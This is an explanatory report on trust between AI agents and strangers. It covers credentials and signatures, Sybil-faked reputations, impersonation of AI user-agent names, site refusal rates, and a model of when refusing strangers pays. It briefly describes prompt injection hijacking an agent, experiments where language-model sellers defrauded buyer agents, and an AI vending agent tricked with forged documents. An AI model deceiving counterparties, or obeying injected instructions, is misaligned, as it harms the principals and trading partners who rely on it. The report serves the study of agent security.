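# Will AI agents deal only with partners they already trust?

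## What would it mean for agents to deal only with partners they trust?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on someone's behalf, for example by fetching web pages, buying goods, negotiating terms or handing work to other agents. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, and the agent, website or firm it deals with is its counterparty. Agents increasingly meet strangers, which are counterparties they have no history with and that nobody they trust has vouched for. An agent can deal with a stranger anyway, ask for proof first, or refuse. If enough agents refuse, they may end up in closed circles, which are groups that deal with one another and offer outsiders no general way in.

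Suppose a dental practice has an agent that buys its supplies. Another agent, apparently acting for a wholesaler in another city, offers it 2,000 boxes of gloves at 20% below the usual price, with half the payment due in advance. Nobody at the practice has heard of the wholesaler. The purchasing agent cannot tell from the message alone who runs the other agent, and the wholesaler may well exist but have nothing to do with it. Even if the wholesaler does run it, the agent may lack permission to sell at that price, or someone may have hijacked it, for instance by prompt injection (planting instructions in text the agent reads so that it works for the attacker). Even an agent that a real firm runs and has authorized to make the offer can take the advance and send nothing.

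Sellers also have trouble trusting a buyer's agent, because existing payment systems assume that a human clicks the buy button. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open specification for purchases made by agents, lists three things a merchant cannot establish today: whether the user authorized the agent to make this purchase, whether the request matches what the user wanted, and who bears the loss if the agent misread its instructions or made up a product detail.

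### Identity, authentication, authorisation and reputation

People often use the words identity, authentication, authorisation and reputation loosely, and a good answer to the question behind one can easily pass for an answer to all four. Identity is who the agent is or acts for. Authentication is the check that its claimed identity is true. Authorisation is what the agent may do. For example, it may be allowed to sell gloves, but not at a 20% discount. Reputation is the record of how the agent has behaved.

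Reputation also differs from trust. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history and trust as a private threshold that the party relying on the agent sets for each job. The dental practice might buy pens on the strength of a dozen good reviews but want years of them before paying in advance for an X-ray machine. A record can also overstate an agent's reliability, since an agent that takes only easy jobs will have few failures. Even an accurate record may not keep an agent honest. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent that can keep earning from its good reputation or cheat once, for a large gain, and start again from a worse position. The agent stays honest only if the future income it would lose, plus the cost of starting again and any penalty, exceeds what it could gain by cheating. A good reputation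 also increases that potential gain, because it attracts bigger orders.

None of the four words covers hijacking. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) says that present methods authenticate the container and leave the content unchecked, so an agent with valid credentials can exceed its mandate right after presenting them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds the same limits in decentralised identifiers, a standard for identities that do not depend on any one platform. These identifiers do not by themselves establish that an agent has legal authority to act, or that it is unmodified since it received its credentials. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposal for a common trust layer between agents, raises three more questions: whether the agent's advertised skills are genuine, whether its authority can only shrink as it passes from one agent to the next, and whether anyone can later attribute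 its actions to it.

Official guidance has so far started with the easier cases. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on identification, authentication and authorisation for agents. The project covers only agents inside an enterprise and expressly leaves external agents from untrusted sources, such as the glove seller, for later. It was still collecting comments in November 2026, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a page from the institute's cybersecurity centre, NCCoE (the page uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", to mean AI).

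### Signatures, certificates and attestations

Nearly every technical answer starts from the digital signature. The agent's operator generates two linked numbers, called keys, and keeps one secret while making the other public. A fixed calculation on the message and the secret key produces a short string, called the signature. Anyone with the public key can then run a second calculation to confirm that the signature was made from this message with the matching secret key. The check fails if even one digit of the price has been changed. Under a sound signature scheme, forging a signature that passes the check without the secret key is computationally infeasible. To rule out a recording of an earlier exchange, the purchasing agent can ask the other agent to sign a new random number.

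This establishes only that the holder of a certain key sent the message. A certificate is a statement that the key belongs to a particular name, signed by an issuer whose public key the recipient already has. Web browsers come with a list of issuers they accept, and a secure site presents a certificate for its domain name from one of them. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) write that the web's certificate system "authenticates domains, not conduct". The issuer of an ordinary certificate checks only that the applicant controls the domain, so a swindler who registers a plausible domain can get one too.

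With the certificate, the purchasing agent no longer needs to know the wholesaler, but it does need a reason to believe the issuer. The same is true of credentials in general. A credential is a signed statement about an agent, such as who runs it or what it may buy, that others can check.

In an attestation, a third party or secure hardware vouches for such a fact. It can cover things a name does not, such as which software is running. One system that Otsuka and colleagues describe compares a program's fingerprint with a registered value before issuing the program a short-lived identity document. This check would expose a swapped program, but it would not help if the right program had just read a web page containing malicious instructions. An operator or a thief can also copy an agent and its key any number of times, and nothing in the key distinguishes the copies.

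### Four degrees of openness

How much proof an agent demands, and who can supply it, together determine how open it is.

| Degree | Whom the agent accepts | What a newcomer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open door | Anyone | Nothing |
| Open credential | Anyone with a credential that is available to all who meet published conditions | Meet the conditions and obtain the credential |
| Membership | Members of a particular network | Join the network, on its terms |
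| Named partners | Counterparties on its allowlist, a list that excludes everyone else | Persuade whoever keeps the list |

ERC-8004 is a set of public blockchain registries where anyone may register an agent and anyone except an agent's own controllers may review it. Xiong and colleagues collected its records up to May 2026 and found more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains. Only 3 to 15 per cent, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and at least one working address. The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation ranged from a quarter of a cent to five and a half cents. The researchers flagged 59 to 91 per cent of reviewers as probable Sybils, which are identities created by one party to pose as many. Creating such identities is an easy way around the rule against reviewing one's own agent. On Base, one of the three blockchains, 87 per cent of the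 rated agents had no valid reviews left after the researchers removed the suspect ones.

Flagging is an inference from patterns of coordination, so the exact shares could change. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* had already shown that, without a logically central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions. Some of the damage on ERC-8004 also occurs because its reviews seldom refer to a transaction that anyone can verify. A system open to anyone might do less badly if each review had better evidence behind it.

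An agent that demands an open credential is selective but not closed. It may turn away most strangers, but every honest one knows how to get the credential and can do so without an existing partner's approval. Driving licences work like this, as do the warnings that browsers show for sites without a secure connection. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses those warnings as a model for warning agents away from others that lack certain safeguards. A credential also doesn't have to reveal who is behind an agent. Chan and colleagues point out that an issuer can link an agent to a legal person and withhold the name until someone needs it, say for a lawsuit, or can confirm only that some real person is responsible. A counterparty would care about this largely because it offers the prospect of recourse.

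A membership network can be open or closed to newcomers. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (Xu, 2026) describes OpenAgenet, a governed network with a public pilot. Registrars check a newcomer's evidence, a central service accepts or rejects the registration, and directories list only what that service has accepted. The network is not closed, because outsiders have a procedure for joining. It would become closed if the procedure lapsed or if existing members could veto a rival.

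Agent payments are expected to begin with allowlists. The first version of AP2 bases trust, for the near future, on "manually curated allow lists of approved agents", with shopping agents, payment providers and possibly merchants each keeping their own. Its designers hope for real-time checks later, built on web standards such as proof of domain ownership. From the start, the protocol has also included mandates, which are signed records of what an agent may buy. But AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* still allows a merchant to rely on a "trust list of Agent Providers" in place of the user's own signature. The rest of this report is largely about whether such lists will be temporary or permanent.

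One agent can use several of these degrees for different kinds of dealing. The dental practice's agent might read price lists from anyone, pay only sellers with a credential, and pay in advance only to named partners. It therefore makes more sense to ask how open each kind of dealing is than how open the agent is.

### Three reasons for closing

An agent's operator may refuse to deal with strangers because it fears deception, because refusing is good for business, or because its system and the stranger's cannot understand each other. These reasons look much the same from outside, but their remedies have little in common.

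In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) try to separate acceptable reasons for platforms to block agents from unacceptable ones. They accept fraud prevention, safety, third-party privacy and server load. They reject protecting a competitive position and data lock-in, which means keeping customers by making it hard for them to take their data elsewhere, and they warn that a platform can cite security as a pretext for either. Their test is proportionality, meaning that a restriction should serve its stated aim, no milder measure should be enough, and the harms should not outweigh the benefits. Server load doesn't fit any of the three reasons above very well, because it is an expense that a fee or a rate limit would deal with.

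If an operator refuses unfamiliar agents because it fears fraud, it should become more willing to admit them once it can check who runs them, what they are authorized to do and whom to sue. If it still refuses agents with sound credentials while admitting its own agent on weaker evidence, commercial interest is probably a better explanation than fear. Such refusals may lead to walled gardens, ecosystems whose owners decide which agents may reach their users. These raise questions of market power that better credentials would not settle.

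Incompatibility is the reason most likely to fade. Marro and Torr (2025) argue in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* that agents built on language models can translate between data formats and operate websites made for people, so connecting two systems no longer takes weeks of engineering. They note that agents' scores on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, rose from about 9 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in January 2026, compared with 78 per cent for people. They treat law as a separate barrier, because terms of service often forbid automated access. A firm usually adopts such a clause out of fear or self-interest, and the clause can remain in force after any technical obstacle is gone.

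Their argument does not fully extend to credentials. Otsuka and colleagues find that the products now on sale differ both in credential formats and in trust roots, the issuers at the end of a chain of vouching. An agent can learn to read a credential in an unfamiliar format in seconds, but reading it gives the agent no reason to believe the issuer.

### What would count as fragmentation

Xu expects the agent ecosystem to fragment quickly if every operator sets its own rules for admission, credentials and directories. Testing this forecast requires something to count, and there are four reasonable candidates.

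The most direct measure of whether agents deal only with partners they trust is the share of strangers they refuse. This share should exclude fraudulent strangers, since a healthy market would refuse them too. The share is hard to find out, though. Pattison and colleagues note that platforms often secretly block agents or degrade their service, so an agent's principal may see only a slow page or an empty result. An audit could get around this by sending pairs of agents with identical requests, one known to the counterparty and one unknown, and comparing how they are treated.

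Another measure is how often one network accepts credentials issued by another. Among *n* networks there are *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of issuer and receiver, so ten networks make 90 pairs. If the receiver accepts the issuer's credentials in 80 of them, a newcomer needs one credential, but if that happens in only 5, the newcomer may need nearly ten. Weighting the pairs by how much business they carry would keep a large number of tiny networks from dominating the result.

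A newcomer faces fees, waiting time, and lost business while nobody trusts it. Removing all of these burdens is the wrong goal. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied a game in which players meet at random and can replace a bad name for free. They proved that once a few players are malicious or make mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves substantially more cooperation than one in which newcomers put up with bad treatment for a while. Entry fees let newcomers be trusted at once, but shut out those who stand to gain little. Their preferred remedy gives each person a single free identifier per arena, unconnected to the person's real name and impossible to replace. An honest newcomer can then enter freely, while a cheat cannot return under a new identifier. For agents, too, the difficulty of getting in for the first time and the difficulty of getting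 back in after misconduct both matter, and fragmentation shows up in the difficulty of getting in for the first time.

The last measure is the volume of dealing between circles, compared with what would be expected if partners matched at random. If circle *i* accounts for a share *s*ᵢ of all dealing, random matching would put the share crossing a boundary at 1 − Σ*s*ᵢ². For ten circles of equal size that is 90 per cent, so an observed 30 per cent would be a third of the expected level. Some shortfall has nothing to do with trust. Dental practices buy mostly from dental suppliers, whatever their agents think of strangers. A fall in the ratio over time, among firms whose needs have not changed, would be much harder to explain by factors other than trust.

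## How often are AI agents impersonated, and are honest ones refused?

Most measurements of impersonation come from website logs, so they cover agents that buy or negotiate less well than those that read pages. A program that requests a page sends its name in a short text called the user-agent string. OpenAI's program for fetching pages while someone uses ChatGPT is called ChatGPT-User, and Anthropic's equivalent is Claude-User. Other names belong to crawlers, which gather pages in bulk to build search indexes or train models. The name alone doesn't prove who sent the request, because anyone can send any name by changing a line of code.

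### Checking a name against an address

The larger AI companies publish the internet addresses their programs use, so a site can check whether a request in a company's name came from one of that company's addresses. The owner of a small new website ran this check on two weeks of logs and described the results in Search Engine Journal's *81.8% Of My ‘AI Assistant’ Traffic Was Fake*. Of 33 requests in the name of an AI assistant, only 6 came from a listed address. Some of the other 27 were for files where site operators sometimes leave passwords by mistake, which an assistant would have no reason to read. Another 799 requests used the name of Googlebot, Google's crawler, but only 107 of them came from Google. Two weeks of logs from one obscure site are too little data to estimate how common impersonation is across the web.

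The check is sometimes inconclusive. Twenty requests to the same site used the name of CCBot, the crawler run by Common Crawl, which supplies training data for many AI models. None came from a listed address, but a second check, on the host name registered for the address, found no record for 16 of the requests. The site's owner concluded that they were false only after looking up who owned the addresses and finding no trace of the site in Common Crawl's archive. Of 36 requests in the name of Perplexity's crawler, 24 failed the check, but some of those may have been genuine because Perplexity sometimes uses addresses missing from its own list.

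Many honest agents have no address list to appear on. DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis* reports that 80 per cent of AI agents offer no better identification than a name. Some agents run on the user's own computer and use the user's address, while others share servers with unrelated programs. An address check works well for a large company with its own servers but badly for almost everyone else.

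### How many requests carry a false name

DataDome sells protection against bots, so it has a reason to look for impostors and publicise them. *The AI Traffic Report* (DataDome, 2026) covers January and February and counts 16.4 million requests that falsely claimed to come from Meta-ExternalAgent and 7.9 million that falsely claimed to come from ChatGPT-User. Together, these made up about 0.3 per cent of the 7.9 billion AI requests that DataDome's network handled in those two months. PerplexityBot had the highest rate of impersonation, at nearly 2.4 per cent. Meta-ExternalAgent, which was impersonated most often, collects training data and acts for no user, so it isn't an agent in the sense used here.

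The true rate could be higher or lower than these figures. Rijo (2026) points out in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* that sites that pay for protection may attract more attacks than the average site. But about 60 per cent of DataDome's customers also have a basic filter in front of its system, and the requests that filter removes aren't counted. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* that DataDome's network received nearly 25 billion AI requests in the third quarter of 2026, a monthly rate about twice that of January and February. If the rate of impersonation had stayed the same, the number of false requests would have about doubled too.

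HUMAN Security, a rival vendor, reported much higher rates. Its *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025) classes 5.7 per cent of all requests made under AI crawlers' names during two weeks of July 2025 as false. For ChatGPT-User the share was one in six, or about 2 million false requests a day against 10 million real ones. Nearly all of these false requests came from the same part of Microsoft's cloud that OpenAI uses, and some came from addresses next to OpenAI's listed ranges. HUMAN Security attributes this to skilled impostors who rent servers near the real ones to get past careless checks.

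An incomplete list, or a quirk in how a network logs requests, could produce a similar pattern. Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, studied four weeks of logs from Glasp, a site they co-founded. The site's network provider failed to verify 50.6 per cent of the requests in ChatGPT-User's name, but only 1 per cent of the requests were both unverified and from outside the networks OpenAI is known to use. The remaining unverified requests matched the verified ones almost one for one each day, and the researchers think they are probably second log entries for the same fetches rather than impersonation.

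Duplicate entries don't explain HUMAN Security's count, because they would have risen and fallen with the real traffic. Its false requests held steady at about 2 million a day while the real ones moved between roughly 9 and 12 million. Some of the difference between the vendors could come from their customers, their dates or their rules for sorting requests. An impersonation rate of a few per cent seems a fair guess for well-known names on commercial sites, with wide variation from name to name. The rate for Perplexity-User is hard even to guess. The provider verified none of the requests made to Glasp under that name, and 99 per cent came from networks not known to be Perplexity's. Those requests could have come from impostors or from Perplexity using other networks.

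Concentrated attacks don't show up in an average rate either. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one that the security firm Cequence found in October 2026. In one week, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer agent, all of them failed attempts to sign in with stolen passwords. That was about one and a half times the number of genuine agent visits Cequence counted that week across five industries. In a separate sample of genuine visits, 85 per cent involved only reading pages or comparing products. About one in seven went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account, and an impostor could do real damage in those visits.

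### What sites serve under each name

*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) tested how sites react to the name a visitor gives by changing only that name. Cloaking means showing some visitors a different page from the one others get. In October 2026, the researchers took a list of the 10,000 most popular domains and requested each page under 15 identities in random order. They also made three ordinary Chrome requests, one before, one after and one at a random point in between. All 18 requests came from the same address and the same software, within a minute or two. After the researchers removed domains that did not serve Chrome a page and merged national versions of the same site, 4,705 sites remained.

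Pages also change by themselves, as headlines rotate and advertisements are replaced. The researchers therefore measured how much the two outer Chrome copies differed and subtracted that from the difference between the agent's copy and the closer Chrome copy. If *d* is the difference between two texts, from 0 for identical to 1 for nothing in common, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the outer Chrome copies and *a* is the agent's copy, the measure is

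min[*d*(*r*₁, *a*), *d*(*r*₂, *a*)] − *d*(*r*₁, *r*₂).

For example, suppose the Chrome copies differ by 0.10 and the agent's copy differs from the closer one by 0.12. The result is 0.02, which is below the threshold of 0.05, so the page counts as unchanged. A separate measure counted added text. The third Chrome request tested the method, since any site that seemed to treat it differently had to be a false alarm. This happened on 0.9 per cent of sites. Without these corrections it would have been 7.2 per cent, nearly as high as the rate for the AI names. When the researchers altered pages themselves, the method caught 97 per cent of the alterations.

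When the researchers requested pages under the name ChatGPT-User, they got the same page as Chrome on 74 per cent of sites, an altered page on 5 per cent and a refusal on 21 per cent. A refusal meant an error, a block page, a challenge or no reply within 25 seconds, at a site that served all three Chrome requests.

| Name sent | Kind of program | Sites refusing (%) | Sites altering the page (%) |
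|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, third request | Browser (control) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Firefox | Browser | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Unknown research bot | Bot of no known company | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Claude-User | Fetches pages for a user | 17.7 | 3.2 |
| Perplexity-User | Fetches pages for a user | 20.3 | 3.4 |
| ChatGPT-User | Fetches pages for a user | 21.2 | 4.6 |
| OAI-SearchBot | AI search crawler | 20.5 | 4.4 |
| PerplexityBot | AI search crawler | 20.9 | 4.3 |
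| CCBot | Training crawler | 25.3 | 3.9 |
| GPTBot | Training crawler | 26.2 | 4.3 |
| ClaudeBot | Training crawler | 27.8 | 4.1 |
| Googlebot | Search crawler | 21.6 | 5.3 |
| Bingbot | Search crawler | 21.7 | 5.4 |
| HeadlessChrome | Automated browser | 18.6 | 2.0 |
| python-requests | Programming tool | 23.1 | 2.6 |

When the researchers went back four or five days later, 98.6 per cent of the refusals of AI names recurred. The refusal rate depended on where the requests came from. The figures in the table are from a university network. In a smaller sample, 13 to 23 per cent of sites refused requests under AI names from a home connection, and 7 to 16 per cent refused them from a data centre in Australia. Among sites ranked from 10,000 to 1 million in popularity, only 8 to 11 per cent refused requests under the names used to fetch pages for users.

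Few of these sites had announced a ban in robots.txt, a public file where site owners can list the programs they do not want. Programs are supposed to read and obey it. Among refusals of programs that fetch pages for users, 88 per cent came from sites whose robots.txt permitted the program. And 62 per cent of the sites whose robots.txt barred such a program served it anyway. A survey of robots.txt files would therefore be a poor guide to which agents can read which sites.

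Many refusals come from an intermediary that handles a site's traffic. Cloudflare and Akamai, two of the largest, handle traffic for 49 per cent of the sites and account for 75 per cent of the refusals. They treat unfamiliar names very differently. Sites behind Akamai refused the unknown bot 32 per cent of the time, compared with 0.9 per cent for sites behind Cloudflare. For ChatGPT-User, the figures were 45 per cent and 27 per cent.

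Deliberate deception in the pages themselves was rare. Sites also made most of the alterations for the unknown bot, and many were simpler versions of a page for anything that is not a browser. After checking the suspicious passages by hand, Chen and colleagues found only four sites that addressed AI systems in text hidden from browsers. One was a major news publisher whose pages for AI programs carried a bank's sponsored text, which neither human readers nor Googlebot received. The method covers only text, so it would miss a change to an image.

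Refusals affect what users learn. The researchers had six openly available language models summarise pages and answer a question about them, once using the agent's copy and once using Chrome's. Another model then judged whether a user would get materially different information. Two Chrome copies of the same page sometimes led to different answers too, so the researchers subtracted that rate. The share of materially different answers exceeded it by 83 to 100 percentage points for refused pages and 61 to 78 points for shortened pages. The result for refusals is unsurprising, since the model had only a block page to work from. An agent in real use could look for the information elsewhere, though its user might never learn that the first source had blocked the agent.

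### Are the refusals aimed at impostors or at AI?

The 21 per cent of sites that refused "ChatGPT-User" were turning away a harmless impostor, since the researchers were not OpenAI, so the figure is not the rate at which sites refuse honest agents. To see how a genuine agent fares, the researchers asked Anthropic's own fetcher to retrieve 180 pages that had refused them under the name Claude-User. It retrieved 77 per cent of the pages and declined to fetch another 14 per cent because of robots.txt or a similar opt-out. The sites blocked it on only 2 per cent. If those proportions held for every site that refused the name, about 4 per cent of sites would be closed to the real Claude-User, compared with 17.7 per cent for a self-declared one. That estimate is rough, because it rests on one company's fetcher and 180 pages.

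Chen and colleagues conclude that the sites were enforcing a rule against impersonation. But the sites might instead dislike AI companies, which copy their pages, load their servers and answer questions that would otherwise have brought in readers and advertising revenue. Only 5.7 per cent of sites refused the unknown bot, but that fits both explanations, because the bot did not claim to belong to any company. Sites therefore had no AI name to object to and no false claim to detect.

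The Googlebot figures are better evidence, because most site owners want Google to list them. Sites refused a false Googlebot 21.6 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as a false ChatGPT-User. Dislike of AI can hardly explain that, or the success of Anthropic's fetcher, which reads pages for the same purpose whether or not a site can verify it. Popular sites therefore seem to refuse programs that fetch pages for users mainly because those programs can't prove their identity.

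Popular sites refused training crawlers 25 to 28 per cent of the time, somewhat more often than they refused the false Googlebot. The gap was much wider at less popular sites, which refused training crawlers 20 to 22 per cent of the time and the false Googlebot 10 per cent. If the Googlebot rate is a fair measure of how often sites act against false names, objections to AI training explain about a fifth of the refusals of training crawlers at popular sites and half at the others. The gap was especially large at news publishers and adult sites, which have a lot of content to protect. Another 3.9 per cent of all refusals of AI names were requests for payment, which are plainly about revenue.

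Some refusals have nothing to do with impostors or AI. Sites turned away python-requests, the default name of a common programming tool, 23 per cent of the time, although the name belongs to no AI company and using it does not misrepresent who is behind the request. Retail, travel, finance and government sites tend to refuse all automated visitors, including the unknown bot. This matters for agents that shop, because travel sites refused the programs that fetch pages for users 37 per cent of the time and retail sites 29 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for software and documentation sites.

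Sites also don't seem to refuse a name more often when it is impersonated more. PerplexityBot had the highest rate of impersonation in DataDome's count, while on Glasp's site the provider could not verify only 0.2 per cent of the requests from OAI-SearchBot. Popular sites refused the two names at nearly the same rate, 20.9 and 20.5 per cent. The comparison is loose because the two traffic counts come from different sites and months, but it suggests that sites and their intermediaries apply one rule to a whole list of known names. If so, a fall in impersonation might do little to reduce refusals until someone revised the rule, while a reliable way to prove a name would help at once.

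The unknown bot's results matter most for whether agents will deal only with partners they already trust, because it was the closest thing in the study to an honest stranger. It used a name nobody recognised and did not pretend to be a known bot or browser. Among sites that served a simple program calling itself Chrome, about 94 per cent of the popular ones and 96.5 per cent of the less popular ones also served the unknown bot. Newcomers can therefore still read public pages on most of the web. These figures slightly overstate their access, because they leave out sites that refuse any simple program, even one calling itself Chrome. In a smaller test against a full browser, about a tenth of sites refused such programs.

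### Why most sites let a false ChatGPT in

DataDome reports that it sent requests falsely identified as ChatGPT-User to 698,214 sites. Of these, 79.7 per cent let the requests through and 17.8 per cent blocked them. The company concludes that nearly four in five sites cannot tell a real AI agent from an impostor, even though OpenAI publishes the addresses needed to check.

The two results are nearly the same. Using the same name, Chen and colleagues got a page, altered or not, from 79 per cent of popular sites. DataDome presents the large share of sites that let the impostor in as a security failure, while the cloaking study concentrates on the roughly one-fifth that didn't.

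The close match is partly a coincidence. DataDome tested far more sites, including many less popular ones, where the later study found refusal rates of only 8 to 11 per cent for this kind of name. DataDome's rate of 17.8 per cent may be higher because it would include sites that stop any simple program, whatever its name, as DataDome reports no comparison with a browser. The tests also took place at least seven months apart.

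DataDome's conclusion also goes further than its data. A site that serves a page to a bot posing as ChatGPT may be unable to detect the impostor, or its owner may not care. A dental supplier with a public price list, for example, loses little when a bot reads it under a false name. DataDome's newer test, which Rijo describes, has the same weakness. In June 2026 the company sent ten kinds of test bot to the home pages of 21,491 popular sites, and 65.3 per cent let all ten in. A home page is the page an owner most wants others to see, and the test doesn't show whether the sites would have let the bots check out.

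Cequence advises its customers to save extra checks for payments, changes of payee and changes to account control, according to Pogorelec. A site that followed this advice would fail DataDome's test and still protect those actions well. But if a site relaxes its defences for visitors who call themselves ChatGPT, an attacker can get past them by using that name.

### Honest agents that pass as browsers

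An agent's operator can often get around a refusal by sending a browser's name instead. Chen and colleagues found that 61 per cent of the refusals they met under AI names disappeared when the same program used Chrome's name. On a home connection, 69 per cent disappeared. An operator who can't prove that an AI name is genuine therefore loses access by using it.

Some agents already visit websites without identifying themselves as agents. In September 2026, a day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, a telecom company noticed new automated traffic on its sites. Within three weeks, the traffic had grown from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000, Pogorelec writes. The visitors signed in, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts, all under the name of an ordinary desktop browser. A browser update revealed that they were automated. The company's human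 customers took about two weeks to move to the new version, while this traffic switched almost completely in 48 hours, as machines under one operator's control would. The company judged the traffic harmless and let it continue.

*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) uses unique markers planted on test sites to trace which programs supply web pages to AI chatbots. Some of the programs used generic browser names, so a site owner who blocks every known AI name can still be supplying pages to an AI system.

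Honest agents that pass as ordinary browsers make impostors harder to detect. A site can check a visitor claiming to be ChatGPT-User against a list of addresses, but no such list exists for Chrome, which runs on billions of ordinary computers. As more honest agents pass as browsers, sites have to rely more on behaviour to tell them from attackers, which is difficult because both behave like automated software. Signed requests, which let an operator prove an agent's name without owning a known address, could remove the penalty agents face for identifying themselves.

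### Deception between trading agents

None of the web measurements cover sales between agents, and few such sales exist to measure. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes an analyst at the research firm PitchBook who says agents cannot fully take part in the online economy until someone solves payment and liability. PitchBook estimates that agents today do only about 1 per cent of the work that could plausibly go to them.

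Most evidence of agents cheating one another therefore comes from experiments. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) tests language models in a market like car repair, where the seller knows what the customer needs and the customer cannot easily check. When the agents dealt with each other repeatedly, sellers often defrauded buyers and got away with it, because the buyers paid attention mainly to price. Instructing the sellers to care about others reduced the dishonesty. The experiment used GPT-5.1, and newer models may behave differently. The literature review in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) likewise finds, across many studies, that agents become less honest once lying benefits them more than honesty.

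These are warnings about what could happen. The OECD's *Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities* (2025) classes a well-known simulation of shopping agents as a "hazard", a label for cases with no documented harm. In one real case, recounted by Microsoft Research, the deceivers were journalists, not AI agents. They persuaded an AI system that ran a vending machine to give away snacks, partly by showing it forged documents.

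The best-documented case from a live market for agents comes from Agoragentic, which runs a market where agents buy services from other agents. On 2 March 2026, two days after the market launched, a seller called Revenue Cell 27b3 listed 15 services at one cent per call. The seller's operator then created 30 buyer agents, eight of them within 34 seconds, and had them call those services 6,039 times in under four hours. These calls made up 96 per cent of all activity the market had recorded. They also gave the seller enough successful sales for the "Audited" tier, which required 100.

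The marketplace had already written software that would have caught this, but nobody had switched it on. Staff found the scheme in a routine audit, banned the seller, Revenue Cell, and suspended its buyers. They reported that no other user lost money and that all of Revenue Cell's buyers were fake, so it had not yet used its forged reputation to win a real customer.

Faking the sales cost little because the operator was paying itself and lost only the marketplace's fee, a twentieth of each one-cent payment. The fees came to five cents for 100 sales and about three dollars for all 6,039. The five cents is close to the few cents that Xiong and colleagues estimated for faking a reputation on ERC-8004. Once caught, the operator also lost a five-dollar deposit and whatever was left in its accounts.

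## When does it pay to refuse strangers?

Refusing every stranger can be sensible even when nine in ten are honest, because one fraud can cost more than a dozen good deals bring in. The right choice depends on what an agent stands to gain and lose, how well it can check strangers, and what it could get from partners it already knows.

### Weighing a stranger against a known partner

Suppose the dental practice's agent needs a case of supplies that usually costs $200. A stranger offers it for $190, payable in advance. If the stranger is honest, the practice gains $10; call this gain *g*. If the stranger is dishonest, nothing arrives. The practice loses its $190, the loss *L*, and still has to buy the case elsewhere at the usual price. If a share *p* of strangers are dishonest, dealing with them unchecked brings in, on average,

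(1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*.

This is above zero only if *p* is below *g*/(*g* + *L*), which here is 10/200, or 5 per cent. The limit equals the stranger's 5 per cent discount, as it always does when a buyer pays the full price in advance.

A buyer who pays less up front can tolerate many more swindlers. The glove wholesaler in the opening example offered 20 per cent off and wanted half the payment in advance. For every $100 of gloves at the usual price, the practice stood to gain $20 or lose $40, so the deal would be worth taking if fewer than one in three such strangers were swindlers. But swindlers can afford generous discounts on goods they never intend to send, so they are probably more common among strangers offering 20 per cent off than among those offering 5.

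The agent can also pay for a check before it orders. If the check costs *c* and catches a share *d* of deceivers, the average gain becomes

(1 − *p*)*g* − *p*(1 − *d*)*L* − *c*.

Or it can buy from a supplier it knows for $193, which gives a smaller but safe gain, *k*, of $7. If a check costs $1 and 10 per cent of strangers are dishonest, the options compare as follows.

| What the agent does | Average gain per case |
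|---|---|
| Deals with strangers unchecked | −$10.00 |
| Deals with strangers after a check that catches 90% of deceivers | $6.10 |
| Buys from the known supplier | $7.00 |
| Deals with strangers after a check that catches 99% of deceivers | $7.81 |

If its check catches nine in ten deceivers, the agent would still do better to stay with its known supplier, because every fraud that gets through wipes out the gain from 19 honest deals. Dealing with strangers becomes the better choice only once the check catches about 95 per cent of deceivers.

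For very small purchases, checking a seller can cost as much as the buyer stands to gain. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, collected 66 million payments made between March and August 2026 through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services. The median payment was one cent. If a service costs one cent and is worth one and a half cents to the buyer, buying it unchecked pays on average as long as fewer than a third of sellers cheat, and a half-cent check would use up the whole gain. *Anduin* notes that a third party who holds the payment until it has approved the work may require a minimum of $1, a hundred times the median payment.

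In this market, 813 of the 3,656 buyers who paid again in the month after 21 June paid an established provider they had never paid before. Each buyer counted is a blockchain address, and one operator may have several, so the figure is only a rough sign of how willing agents are to deal with strangers.

### How refusals feed on themselves

The share of strangers who are dishonest can rise as honest traders leave the open market for closed circles, which dishonest traders are less likely to get into. If 10 of 100 strangers are dishonest and half of the 90 honest ones leave, 10 of the remaining 55 are dishonest, or about 18 per cent, and even the better check is no longer worth it.

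| Honest strangers who have left | Dishonest share of those remaining | Average gain with the 99% check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $7.81 |
| A quarter | 13% | $7.46 |
| Half | 18% | $6.84 |
| Three quarters | 31% | $5.34 |

Dealing with checked strangers beats the known supplier as long as *p* is below

(*g* − *c* − *k*)/(*g* + (1 − *d*)*L*),

which is 2/11.9, or about 17 per cent. The market reaches that point when 45 per cent of the honest strangers have left. Before then, agents do best by dealing with strangers, so honest strangers have customers and a reason to stay. Past that point, agents do best by refusing them, and the honest strangers who remain lose their customers and leave too. An open market and a set of closed circles can therefore each sustain themselves with the same check and the same ten swindlers.

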